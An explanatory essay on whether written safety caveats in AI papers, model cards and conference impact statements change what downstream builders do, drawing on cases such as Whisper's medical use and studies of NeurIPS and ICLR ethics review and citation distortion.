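# Do written safety caveats in research papers change what downstream builders do?

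## What it would mean for a caveat to change what builders do

A safety caveat is an author's written caution about the limits, hazards or improper uses of their work. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) put caveats in papers, in the documents that accompany models and datasets, and in licences, and some conferences and funding bodies require them. The life sciences have a similar practice for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is research done for good ends whose results someone could easily misuse to cause serious harm. Most caveats address downstream builders, who are people who use a published method, dataset or model to make something else, from a follow-up paper to a product.

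One such caveat concerns Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In the document accompanying the model, the developers advised against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". They disclosed that it may produce text nobody spoke, an error known as hallucination, and urged users to test it in their own setting before deploying it. They also conceded that nobody can confine a model to its intended uses once it is public.

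Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, built a tool on Whisper that transcribes medical consultations. By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it, according to Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*. Although Nabla built on Whisper despite the warning, the company said two days after that article that Whisper's "well-documented limitations" were why it had spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical audio (Nabla, 2024). It had also added a step that checks each statement in a clinical note against the transcript and the patient's context, but a transcript is a poor check on words that the transcription model invented.

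If that account is right, Nabla heeded the caution by modifying the model, and went ahead. But Nabla had another reason to retrain it. The company explained in *How we built the best speech to text engine for medical encounters* that it needed to transcribe the names of drugs and diseases precisely, which would have led it to refine the model even if OpenAI had not mentioned risk. OpenAI's caution also doesn't contain the word "medical", so a builder could decide that a note that a doctor reviews is not a "decision-making context".

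### Forms of written caution

Caveats come in several forms, with different writers and readers.

| Form | What it is | Who writes it | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact statement | A section of a paper on the possible good and bad effects of the work on society | The paper's authors, often because a conference requires it | Reviewers, other researchers, policymakers |
| Limitations section | A passage on where a result or system stops being reliable | Authors or developers | People who would rely on the result |
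| Disclaimer | A short statement that rules out a use or declines responsibility | Authors or developers | Anyone about to use the work |
| Model card | The document that accompanies an AI model and describes its intended uses, limits, training and tests | The developers, sometimes with staff of the hosting site | Engineers and product developers |
| Datasheet | The document that accompanies a dataset and describes how its creators made it, what it contains and how to use it | The dataset's creators | Dataset users, and the creators themselves |
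| Licence term | A condition on reuse | The rights holder | Anyone who copies or modifies the work |
| Hazard notice | A message about a particular danger | Whoever finds the danger | People able to remove it |

The forms overlap. Whisper's model card, for example, has a limitations section and a passage on surveillance that would count as an impact statement in a paper.

Use-restricted licences, acceptable use policies and model cards differ in how strongly they bind users. A use-restricted licence permits reuse but forbids named uses, such as surveillance, and a breach can have legal consequences. An acceptable use policy lists the uses a developer permits and forbids, but it binds users only if a contract or licence says so. A model card binds nobody, and its advice can conflict with the licence on the same model. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, puts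 any deployed use, commercial or not, "currently out of scope". Yet the software company Roboflow correctly tells prospective customers on its *OpenAI CLIP* page that CLIP's MIT licence allows commercial use.

### The chain from author to builder

For a caveat to change what a builder does, an author must write one with usable content, the text must reach the builder, the builder must notice it, and the builder must act on it. Acting here means doing something that the builder would not have done without the caveat. Call these events W, R, N and A. The share of builders whom caveats affect is then a product of conditional probabilities:

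P(affected) = P(W) × P(R given W) × P(N given W and R) × P(A given W, R and N)

This example uses invented figures to show how the rates multiply. Suppose 1,000 builders each reuse a piece of hazardous work, and the work carries a usable caveat for 60% of them. The caveat reaches half of those 600. Of the 300 it reaches, 40% notice it, which leaves 120, and a quarter of these act on it. Caveats have then changed the behavior of 30 builders, or 3%. If a new rule made every author write a usable caveat and nothing else changed, the number would rise to 50. Doubling the share who notice, with no new caveats, would raise it from 30 to 60.

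In practice, putting caveats in every paper would probably also make builders less likely to notice them or act on them. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, a paper on why people fail at security tasks, describes habituation, in which people stop attending to messages they see all the time. Frequent warnings about small hazards can also teach people to ignore warnings about large ones. If universal caveats cut noticing from 40% to 30% and acting from 25% to 20%, caveats would change what 30 builders do, the same number as before the hypothetical rule.

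Losses of this sort are familiar in medicine. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between published research and patient care, starting with the clinician's awareness of a finding and ending with the patient's adherence to treatment. They report that, on average, clinicians and patients routinely follow no more than a third of evidence-based guideline recommendations. Unlike a paragraph in a model card, guidelines have professional bodies behind them.

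Developers of AI models often don't write caveats in the first place. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, about 67% of roughly two million models had a model card, with a median length of about 238 words, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 cards and found a limitations section in 17.4%. Of those sections, 11.6% included a disclaimer, or about one in fifty of all the cards examined. The true share of cards with some warning is likely higher, since developers also put cautions under other headings, as OpenAI did with Whisper.

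Whether a caveat reaches builders depends on how they get the model. The Hugging Face page for Whisper includes a partial copy of OpenAI's original model card, so a builder who downloads the model there has the warning on the same screen. But Burke and Schellmann report that Oracle and Microsoft also offer Whisper in their cloud services. A customer of those services doesn't need to open the Hugging Face page.

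Whether builders notice a caveat depends partly on its form. Cranor places messages on a scale from active ones, which interrupt a task until the person responds, to passive ones, which are available but easy to ignore. A model card is passive. One interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that some people read all the documentation at the start and others only when "they run into a challenge". Builders in the second group don't follow the order of the chain, because they see the caveat after they have started building. Cranor also warns that people skip and repeat stages.

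Acting on a caveat is the hardest link to recognise from outside. *Beyond the threshold*, a paper on clinical guidelines, notes that a study that counts only visible compliance will record a failure when a physician consults a guideline, judges that it does not fit the patient, and sets it aside. Similarly, a builder who reads OpenAI's caution, tests Whisper thoroughly and then deploys it has followed part of the advice, but an outside observer sees only the deployment.

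### Effects that need no builder

A caveat can also affect the person who writes it, even if no builder ever reads it. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) wrote that the primary purpose of a datasheet, for the people who create it, is to encourage reflection. They wanted dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, when plans could still change, and they opposed automating the task for that reason.

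Impact statements have less room to change what builders do. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues analysed the requirement that the AI conference NeurIPS introduced in 2020, and observed in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) that authors have finished the research by the time they submit a paper. Writing the statement can therefore change how they present or release the work, or which project they choose next, but hardly the work itself. Much also depends on whether they take the task seriously. In a survey of NeurIPS authors, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), one respondent admitted, "I wasn't particularly rigorous about it", while others found the exercise valuable.

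Reviewers, funders and regulators may also read caveats. A caveat may lead a reviewer to formally flag the paper as an ethical concern, and an editor may then ask for changes. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that impact statements could help policymakers prepare rules earlier, and that consensus among many statements could help them see which risks researchers take seriously. They also warn that if authors understate or omit risks, both authors and readers may feel safer than they should.

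### What studies measure

Since nobody can observe the whole chain, researchers measure outcomes at particular points along it. The main ones, in rough order of distance from the author, are these:

- The authors' own research: whether people who write caveats go on to change their topics, their methods or what they release.
- Citation: whether later papers cite the work, and whether they repeat the caution when they do.
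- Adoption: how many people download a model or dataset, run it or build on it.
- Terms passed on: whether a derivative, meaning a dataset or model that someone makes from an earlier one by relabelling, filtering or further training, keeps the original restrictions. The retention rate is the share of downstream works that still carry them.
- Deployment: whether someone puts the work to the use that the caveat advised against.

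A change in one of these need not imply a change in another. Researchers can repeat a warning in full in their paper and then do what it advised against, and a company can remove a warning from its documentation after fixing the problem. Downloads are especially easy to misread. The CLIP page showed about 6.4 million downloads in a month, next to a card that puts deployment out of scope, but research use is within scope and the counter does not distinguish the two. Download counts also include automated retrievals by software, as *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Across the 66,909 Hugging Face models in that study, downloads correlated only moderately (0.36) with likes, the site's measure of explicit approval. A successful caveat might lower the download count by driving builders away, raise it by reassuring them that the developer is careful, or leave it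 unchanged while they use the model more cautiously.

Deployment matters most for harm but is the least publicly documented. For example, journalists reported that 40 health systems used Nabla's tool, while the company said two days later that more than 85 healthcare organisations did.

### Why cause is hard to show

The simplest study, comparing works that carry caveats with works that do not, would mislead because riskier work gives authors more to warn about. Road engineers put warning signs on dangerous bends, so bends with signs may well have more crashes than bends without them, even if the signs don't cause crashes. Likewise, a study could find more misuse of models with long warnings because those models were riskier to begin with.

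Popularity also distorts the comparison. In Liang and colleagues' data, fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had cards, but those with cards drew 90.5% of downloads. Among the 100 cards for the most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section, compared with 17.4% of all cards. Wu and colleagues also found, in later data, that popular models had longer cards and more code examples. Good documentation may attract users, but it is at least as plausible that well-funded laboratories make models people want and also have staff to write the cards, or that developers improve a card once a model has an audience.

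The last difficulty is that the clearest successes leave no public record. An engineer who reads the Whisper model card and decides against building a medical product doesn't download the model or publish the decision. Journalists can find the companies that went ahead, so any collection of known cases will make caveats look weaker than they are.

### Difference-in-differences and a decisive experiment

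Economists who cannot assign a policy at random often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. A famous case, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts, is Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in both states in February and again in November. Pennsylvania's change stood in for what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. In symbols,

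effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

Fixed differences between the groups drop out, so it does not matter if one was larger or riskier from the start. The method does need parallel trends, which *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) defines as the assumption that the two groups' average outcomes would have moved in parallel without treatment. This can easily fail with caveats, because a developer may add a warning just when use of a model is taking off, or just after a scandal, so that the timing follows the trend.

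The result can also depend on the choice of scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that models with a new warning go from 100 users to 150 while models without one go from 200 to 300. The warned group gained 50 fewer users, so the warning seems to deter people. But both groups grew by half, so in percentage terms the warning seems to have had no effect. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) argues that this dependence on scale makes parallel trends hard to accept without controversy. Liang and colleagues used the method to test the effect of adding whole model cards to 42 models. They chose the proportional scale by dividing each model's downloads by its earlier average.

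A randomised trial would avoid both problems. A hosting site could take several hundred models with known hazards and ask everyone who requests one to register what they plan to build before they see its page. The site would then show the caveat to a randomly chosen group and neutral text of the same length to the rest. For serious hazards, where withholding a warning would be wrong, it could show everyone the caveat, either in its usual place or as a notice they must acknowledge before downloading. A year or two later, researchers would find out what each person had built and deployed, and whether any derivatives still carried the warning. They could also identify abandoned projects, because everyone had registered a plan.

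The trial would have to be large. If the caveat lowered the share of builders who deploy a model in the way it advises against from 10% to 7%, the trial would need about 1,350 builders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Because colleagues talk to one another, the trial should randomise whole organisations, which raises the number needed. It would still miss any effect that writing a caveat has on the researchers themselves, who would have written theirs before the trial began. Measuring that effect would take a separate trial that randomly selects which researchers have to write a caveat when they start a project.

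## Required impact statements and ethics review at AI conferences

### How the requirement arose

In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed using peer review to make researchers discuss their work's possible harms to society, as well as its benefits, in the papers they submit. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the proposal's goals as making impacts more visible to the research community and encouraging reflection and research on how to reduce harm. Conferences looked like a good place to start because AI researchers need conference papers for their careers and organisers can set conditions for publication.

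In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering "both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. The organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement but could reject one on ethical grounds. These rules are compatible, since the first concerns the statement and the second the research, but Nanayakkara and colleagues thought that together they could cause confusion about how much the statement mattered. About 9% of submissions arrived without a statement, and those that were accepted then had to include one.

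In 2021 the organisers dropped the compulsory section, saying that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced it with a checklist on responsible research that included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put that discussion anywhere in the paper. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI Ethics Statements* that the discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but authors could fill it with anything, so a paragraph on misuse took up space they could have used for another experiment.

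Most authors then stopped writing about impacts. In 2020, about 90% of published papers made at least some attempt at a statement. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) found a discussion of impacts in 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%, by searching for phrases such as "societal impact". The search could have missed discussions that used other words, although the researchers read a dozen papers without a match and found no such discussions.

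*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), by Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, shows a similar gap between required and optional statements. The 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) offered authors an extra page for an optional ethics statement, and 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. The conference on New Interfaces for Musical Expression requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. But most of those 49 kept closely to the topics in the organisers' instructions, which included funding, conflicts of interest and informed consent but not misuse by others. A rule can evidently get almost every author to write something, and its wording strongly influences what they write.

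### Present rules

The three leading machine-learning conferences now have different requirements. The table lists the rules for NeurIPS 2026, the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which took submissions in September 2026.

| Conference | What authors must provide | Where readers can find it | Whose reviews become public |
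|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist that covers societal impact, with no separate section | At the end of the published file, after the references and any appendices | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree |
| ICML 2026 | A separate impact statement, for which a stock sentence may be enough | Just before the references | Accepted papers, and rejected ones if the authors agree |
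| ICLR 2027 | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics; an ethics statement is optional | Before the references, if the authors write one | All papers, including rejected and withdrawn ones |

In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms, and explains that answering "no" to a checklist question is typically no reason to reject a paper. This removes one motive for hiding a hazard. But the answers appear after the references and appendices, and Barnett and colleagues argue that this kind of checklist does not reach a paper's readers at all. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language technology, based its own checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, but it also expects the paper itself to discuss impacts and limitations.

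ICML requires an impact statement, but the statement can be almost empty. If the consequences of the work are those "well established when advancing the field of machine learning", authors can use a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encourage authors to think before using this sentence, since anyone who later flags the paper will see that they used it. The published studies of impact statements mostly cover NeurIPS, so they do not show how many ICML authors choose the stock sentence. ICML demands more for some hazards. For example, it has told authors who use datasets with copyrighted material to acknowledge and address this in the statement.

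NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let reviewers raise ethical concerns about a paper. At NeurIPS and ICML, a committee of ethics reviewers then comments on the flagged paper. The committee cannot reject the paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. ICLR recommends an ethics statement only where authors think their paper raises a question under the conference's code of ethics, so authors who have not noticed a hazard will not write about it unless a reviewer objects. Because ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, outsiders can see what reviewers objected to and what authors did next.

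### What authors wrote

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers published at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions, and few research groups could afford to staff such work.

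By the same count, 185 papers (10%) effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues read all 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to decide which were opt-outs, and treated every longer one as a real attempt. Since a long statement can also be empty, the share that contained nothing useful was probably higher than 10%.

Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but in only 2% of applications papers and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. This partly reflects the organisers' advice to theorists, though three-quarters of theory papers had a statement anyway. The differences within applied research are harder to explain. Statements averaged 265 words in health papers, 255 in computational biology and 223 in language processing, even excluding the GPT-3 paper, but only 166 in computer vision, the field behind face recognition and much automated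 surveillance. Vision researchers did not have less to warn about, although length is a poor measure of quality.

Authors also wrote more readily about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude proxy because an author can describe a benefit to healthcare without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found the same tendency. Some authors mentioned no harms, some denied that there were any, and others added a brief caveat near the end of a list of benefits.

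Nanayakkara and colleagues counted themes that mix social concerns with ordinary technical merits. Efficiency was the most common, in 30% of statements, followed by bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), privacy (19%) and the ability of a method to generalise (15%). Effects on the environment appeared in 10%, and effects on jobs and on the media, including misinformation, in 6% each. Researchers would advertise efficiency and robustness without being required to, so the requirement added most where it prompted discussion of privacy, bias, jobs and the environment. Nanayakkara and colleagues contrast these statements with earlier research on influential machine-learning papers, which found that authors almost never discussed benefits or harms to society.

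About 21% of the 300 statements included a recommendation for using AI safely or effectively. One paper advised practitioners to verify how realistic its modelling assumptions were for their application, which a downstream builder can do. By contrast, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, noted that any such method, including its own, might find military uses. A builder would know this without reading the paper, and it gives them nothing to check or change.

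By 2021 authors had clearer instructions to concentrate on negative impacts. Liu and colleagues analysed a random sample of 231 of that year's 768 impact statements. In 14% of the sample, authors described malicious uses such as deepfakes or surveillance, and in 18% they described problems that could arise if someone used the work outside its intended setting. One group warned that its method for cleaning up noisy images might fail if the noise did not follow the assumed pattern. This second kind of warning is more useful to a well-meaning builder. If the sample is representative, about 6% of all NeurIPS papers in 2021 had one in an impact statement, though others may have had one in a limitations section.

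NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm they identified, but only 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed one, and in five of those cases the authors had already put it into practice. Liu and colleagues found that other authors assigned responsibility to practitioners who would apply the method, to their subfield as a whole, or to future research, but do not report how many chose each. Those who named practitioners often argued that harm depends on the application, which they could not foresee. This is reasonable for a general method, but these authors typically urged "caution" or "care" with little further guidance, so builders who read their statements learn that they are responsible but not what to look for.

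Incentives probably explain much of this. Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen papers had an ethics statement, and authors discussed copyright infringement in only two of those statements. At ISMIR, authors discussed it in 13 of the 29 statements that dealt with ethical implications. The samples are small and the papers differ in subject, but a company that trains models on recorded music has a legal reason not to write about infringement. Its researchers may therefore be less free to discuss infringement than other hazards, even if it is the one that most concerns the company's customers.

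In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman, who worked on both studies that Nanayakkara co-wrote, argued that machine-learning researchers have little training in predicting social consequences and little reason to be frank about them. Since they do know how to review earlier work, she suggested that conferences ask them to cite existing critical research on their kind of technology when they discuss related papers. One reader objected that authors would satisfy the rule by copying the same few critical references from one another, whatever their quality. Hullman's proposal would at least give interested builders some critical research to read, which ICML's stock sentence does not.

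### Whether ethics review changes the research

Ethics review is stronger than a required statement in one respect, because someone other than the author decides whether there is a problem. But in 2020, its first year at NeurIPS, it covered only 13 of more than 9,000 submissions. Prunkl and colleagues recount that the organisers sent a paper to ethics advisers only if a reviewer had flagged it and its technical reviews were strong. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. The process mattered for those 13 papers, but revising an impact statement changes only the caveat, not the method.

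Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material, such as a longer discussion of misuse or more detail about data, in 64 reviews, and removing material in only six. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem almost twice as often as they asked for steps to reduce it (49 reviews against 26). Some argued that it would be unfair to hold one paper responsible for a hazard that belonged to the whole subfield. This is fair to the authors, but if every reviewer reasons this way, a hazard that many papers share will never count against any of them.

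Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and in every case were open to adopting at least some of the suggestions. In one case an ethics reviewer objected to the use of 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had retracted. The authors explained that they had used it simply because an earlier paper had, and promised to replace it. In another case the authors replied that they "actively do not want the model to be used for production purposes", a caution that a builder would want to see in the paper or with the model.

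However, these replies come from a favourable sample. NeurIPS had accepted nearly all of the 50 papers. It rejected another 215 papers with ethics reviews, and those reviews are not public. Authors also wrote their replies while the decision was pending, and the organisers checked only conditionally accepted papers to see whether the authors had kept their promises.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to papers flagged for ethics review after they leave the conference. They collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026, and found 2,498 papers that a reviewer had flagged. The number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers looked for later versions of these in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly works. Because authors often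 retitle a paper before submitting it elsewhere, they searched by authors' surnames and terms from the abstracts as well as by title. They narrowed 6,618 candidates to 601 likely matches, read each one alongside the original submission, and kept 446 public resubmissions.

For each one, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the old and new versions. They counted a change in procedures if the authors altered things like consent, access, oversight or release, and a change in methods if the authors altered the data, models, evaluations or experimental design.

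| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In the last three groups, 76 papers in all, authors had added safety evaluations, obtained consent or ethical approval, removed details that identified people, or restricted access to data, among other things. In the 153 papers in the second group, authors had changed the caveats by revising the limitations, the discussion of harms or the claims. Two-thirds of the authors who responded to the flag therefore did so mainly in words, and the benefit of most of those responses depends on whether anyone downstream reads the words and acts on them.

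To learn about motives, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and invited an author of each to an interview. In the histories, authors often made concessions to reviewers that were missing from the next version of the paper. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors who wanted higher scores had more to gain by answering the others' technical comments. In at least one case, the reviewer who emphasised ethics had also scored the paper higher than the others had.

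Three authors agreed to an interview. One described the resubmitted paper as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought that reviews served "mostly to filter out papers". Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results mostly unchanged, and compared review to a coin flip. The third called peer review "really about an editorial process" and had cut a contested part of the paper, but this author's team had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. It is unclear from the interview whether the ethics flag prompted the new annotation.

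Three people who chose to respond cannot represent the researchers who wrote 1,857 papers. Among other problems, the larger count misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, as Nishi and colleagues acknowledge. They found no resubmission for 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers. Authors may have given up on some for reasons unrelated to a flag and may still be working on others, and the search may have missed some resubmissions. But if flags led authors to drop one in ten of the 1,411, the share of projects with a substantive change would rise from 17% to about 37%.

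The study could just as easily overstate the effect of flags, because it has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Researchers routinely add evaluations and clean up their data between conferences. If, say, 12% of similar unflagged papers had gained the same safeguards, flags would account for only about five of the 17 percentage points. The comparison would be feasible because ICLR publishes unflagged papers too, but someone would have to judge which of them had ethical problems that reviewers missed.

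The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, presumably ones that ICLR accepted. Organisers have the most influence over those papers, and builders are more likely to come across them. Some flags are also mistaken, and an author who rightly keeps the method after a reviewer misreads the paper would still count among the 217. The figures therefore support only the conclusion that authors who take a flagged paper elsewhere usually leave the research as it was. They do not show how much ethics review changes research overall.

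Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags and explain whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern and the authors' response without showing the earlier review to the people judging the paper. Current rules tend to hinder this. NeurIPS reasonably tells reviewers not to look for a paper's previous reviews, because doing so could reveal who wrote it. As a result, a paper can lose its flag by moving to another conference.

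### Review before the research begins

A reviewer of a finished paper can ask for a warning or a safer release, but by then it's late to ask for a different experiment. Life-science journals that screen papers for dual use have the same problem. Nishi and colleagues therefore also propose that conferences review a project's ethics early, before authors may submit the full paper.

Funding bodies are better placed to do this because they see a plan before the work starts and can withhold money. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review applies this approach to AI research. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, also act early, but they mainly consider the people who take part in a study. They would not normally ask what a builder might do with the resulting model.

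Early review does not by itself produce good foresight. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which a British research council required nanoscience researchers to submit a risk register with their grant applications, listing any potential environmental, health or societal impacts and any ethical concerns. Very few applicants addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they described feeling "out of their depth". Applicants who dealt with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

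Unlike NeurIPS authors, those applicants still had time to change their plans, but most of them overlooked the same kinds of harm. Researchers evidently need help recognising what might need changing, as well as time to change it. Funding applicants are also competing for money, usually under criteria that emphasise public benefits, so they may reasonably worry that describing a serious hazard will lose them the grant. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, eventually removed its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to make considering impact part of the project itself.

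### Whether writing a statement teaches foresight

Supporters of impact statements can reply that changing the paper under review was never the main purpose. Prunkl and colleagues suggest that the requirement could in time produce a generation of researchers who have thought hard about the effects of their work and choose their projects accordingly. In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers similarly called ethics review "educational, not prohibitive". If this is right, counting changes to the paper under review would miss the benefit.

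There is some evidence that requiring impact statements may change how researchers work. Most theorists wrote a statement in 2020 even though they could have declined. In the survey of NeurIPS authors from that year, 16% of respondents had sought outside help. A habit of asking colleagues in other fields about misuse could carry over to later work.

The same survey gives reasons for doubt. According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of respondents had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one. An hour's writing at the end of a project probably wouldn't do much to change how a researcher plans the next one. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that authors mostly described impacts in retrospect, which suggests that they had not thought about them while designing the work. This may be partly because NeurIPS announced the rule when many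 projects were already well advanced, an explanation that would not apply in later years.

When impact statements became optional in 2021, only about a third of papers included one. We might expect a higher share if writing a statement in 2020 had persuaded researchers that the exercise was worthwhile. The two years aren't fully comparable, because the page limit had changed and many of the authors were different people, but the low share is still hard to reconcile with a strong effect.

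Liu and colleagues warn that authors who repeatedly write in impact statements that harm depends on other people's choices may come to believe it more firmly and feel less responsible for what they build. They have no measurements of this, so it's as speculative as the hope that statements teach foresight. Both effects are plausible, and they may occur in different people. A researcher who consults an expert on surveillance probably learns something, while one who pastes in a stock sentence learns that this is enough to meet the requirement.

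Finding out whether impact statements change research would require following the same researchers over several years. In 2021 Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it was too early to tell, and suggested interviewing authors and checking whether concerns from one year's statements appeared in the next year's work. Researchers could now do this with much more material, since Ashurst and colleagues published their dataset of the 2020 statements and the people who wrote those statements have had six years to write other papers.

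There is even less evidence about builders. The studies of NeurIPS, ICLR and music papers examine only the papers themselves, and none measures whether an impact statement affects who later cites, adopts or deploys the work. A builder who downloads a model may never open the paper, so these studies can show at most what a builder would find by reading it.

A commenter on Hullman's post proposed a direct test in which NeurIPS would let a random half of its papers omit the impact statement, and someone would check a year later whether those papers had worse effects. A year is probably too short to observe deployment, and "worse" would need a definition. The experiment would be more informative if researchers also tracked whether the authors' next projects included safety evaluations or restricted releases, and whether papers that built on the work repeated its warnings. NeurIPS already runs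 randomised experiments on its review process, with approval from an institutional review board, so it has the means to try this one.

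## Whether warnings survive citation and summary

Builders often learn about a paper from another paper, a code repository, a news story or a summary by a language model. They then see the original's caveats only if that source includes them. Some of the best-documented cases of lost qualifications come from medicine and environmental science. Those qualifications mostly concern how certain a finding is, not how someone might misuse it, but warnings about misuse can be lost in the same way.

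### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers thought that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim, linked by 675 citations, and compared what authors wrote with what their sources had reported.

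Part of the belief was that the protein builds up before other damage appears, which would make it a more plausible cause. The wording of this claim hardened step by step:

1. A laboratory suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease.
2. The authors of a later paper wrote that the deposits come before other damage, without the "may", and cited the laboratory's paper as their source.
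3. The claim spread until 27 papers contained it as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. Of the 37 citations that authors gave for it, nine led to papers that did not discuss timing at all.
4. Researchers applying for US government funding called the build-up of the protein's precursor "an early event" and used this to justify their proposed study. They cited a paper that offered the claim as a hypothesis and another that called it likely on the strength of that same hypothesis.

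A citation can lose a hedge without anyone being dishonest. Authors usually have a sentence or two for each earlier finding, and "precedes" is shorter than "may precede". Someone who reads only the citing paper can't tell that the original said "may".

Evidence against the belief reached later papers even less reliably. Ten papers contained original data on whether the protein was abnormally present. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, and the six that weakened or refuted it received 6%. One of those six reported none of the precursor protein in three of five patients and only a little in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Of the citation chains that Greenberg could trace from later papers to the data, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group, so whatever those reviewers left out was hard to find.

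A study of one belief in one specialty can show how hedges disappear, but not how often they do. Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied a similar method to 3,693 documents on two familiar claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of freshwater withdrawals. Some authors, for example, turned "40–45%" into a plain 40%. Without any new data, an uncertain claim became a fact in 9% of the citation chains and a factual claim became uncertain in about 8%, so there was little overall drift towards certainty for these figures. More seriously, 30–40% of the chains ended in a document that did not contain the figure, so a reader looking for the original qualification would often have found nothing.

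Neither study tracked a warning about misuse. Later authors may repeat a warning about a serious hazard more carefully than a qualifier like "approximately", or they may omit it because it is irrelevant to their own argument.

### How often authors mention a retraction

Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, is the strongest warning a paper can carry. For *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) took 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found 13,252 passages citing them in open-access articles from later years. They counted a passage as acknowledging the retraction if the citing authors mentioned it there or within five sentences, or cited the retraction notice. If one passage qualified, they also counted the article's other passages about the same retracted paper. By this fairly generous standard, 722 passages (5.4%)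 acknowledged the retraction.

Some of the other authors had probably finished writing before the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider left out citations from the calendar year of the retraction, but medical journals can take more than two years to publish a submission. This delay is unlikely to explain most of the other 94.6%. Authors also cited papers in much the same parts of their articles after retraction as before, mainly the introduction and the discussion.

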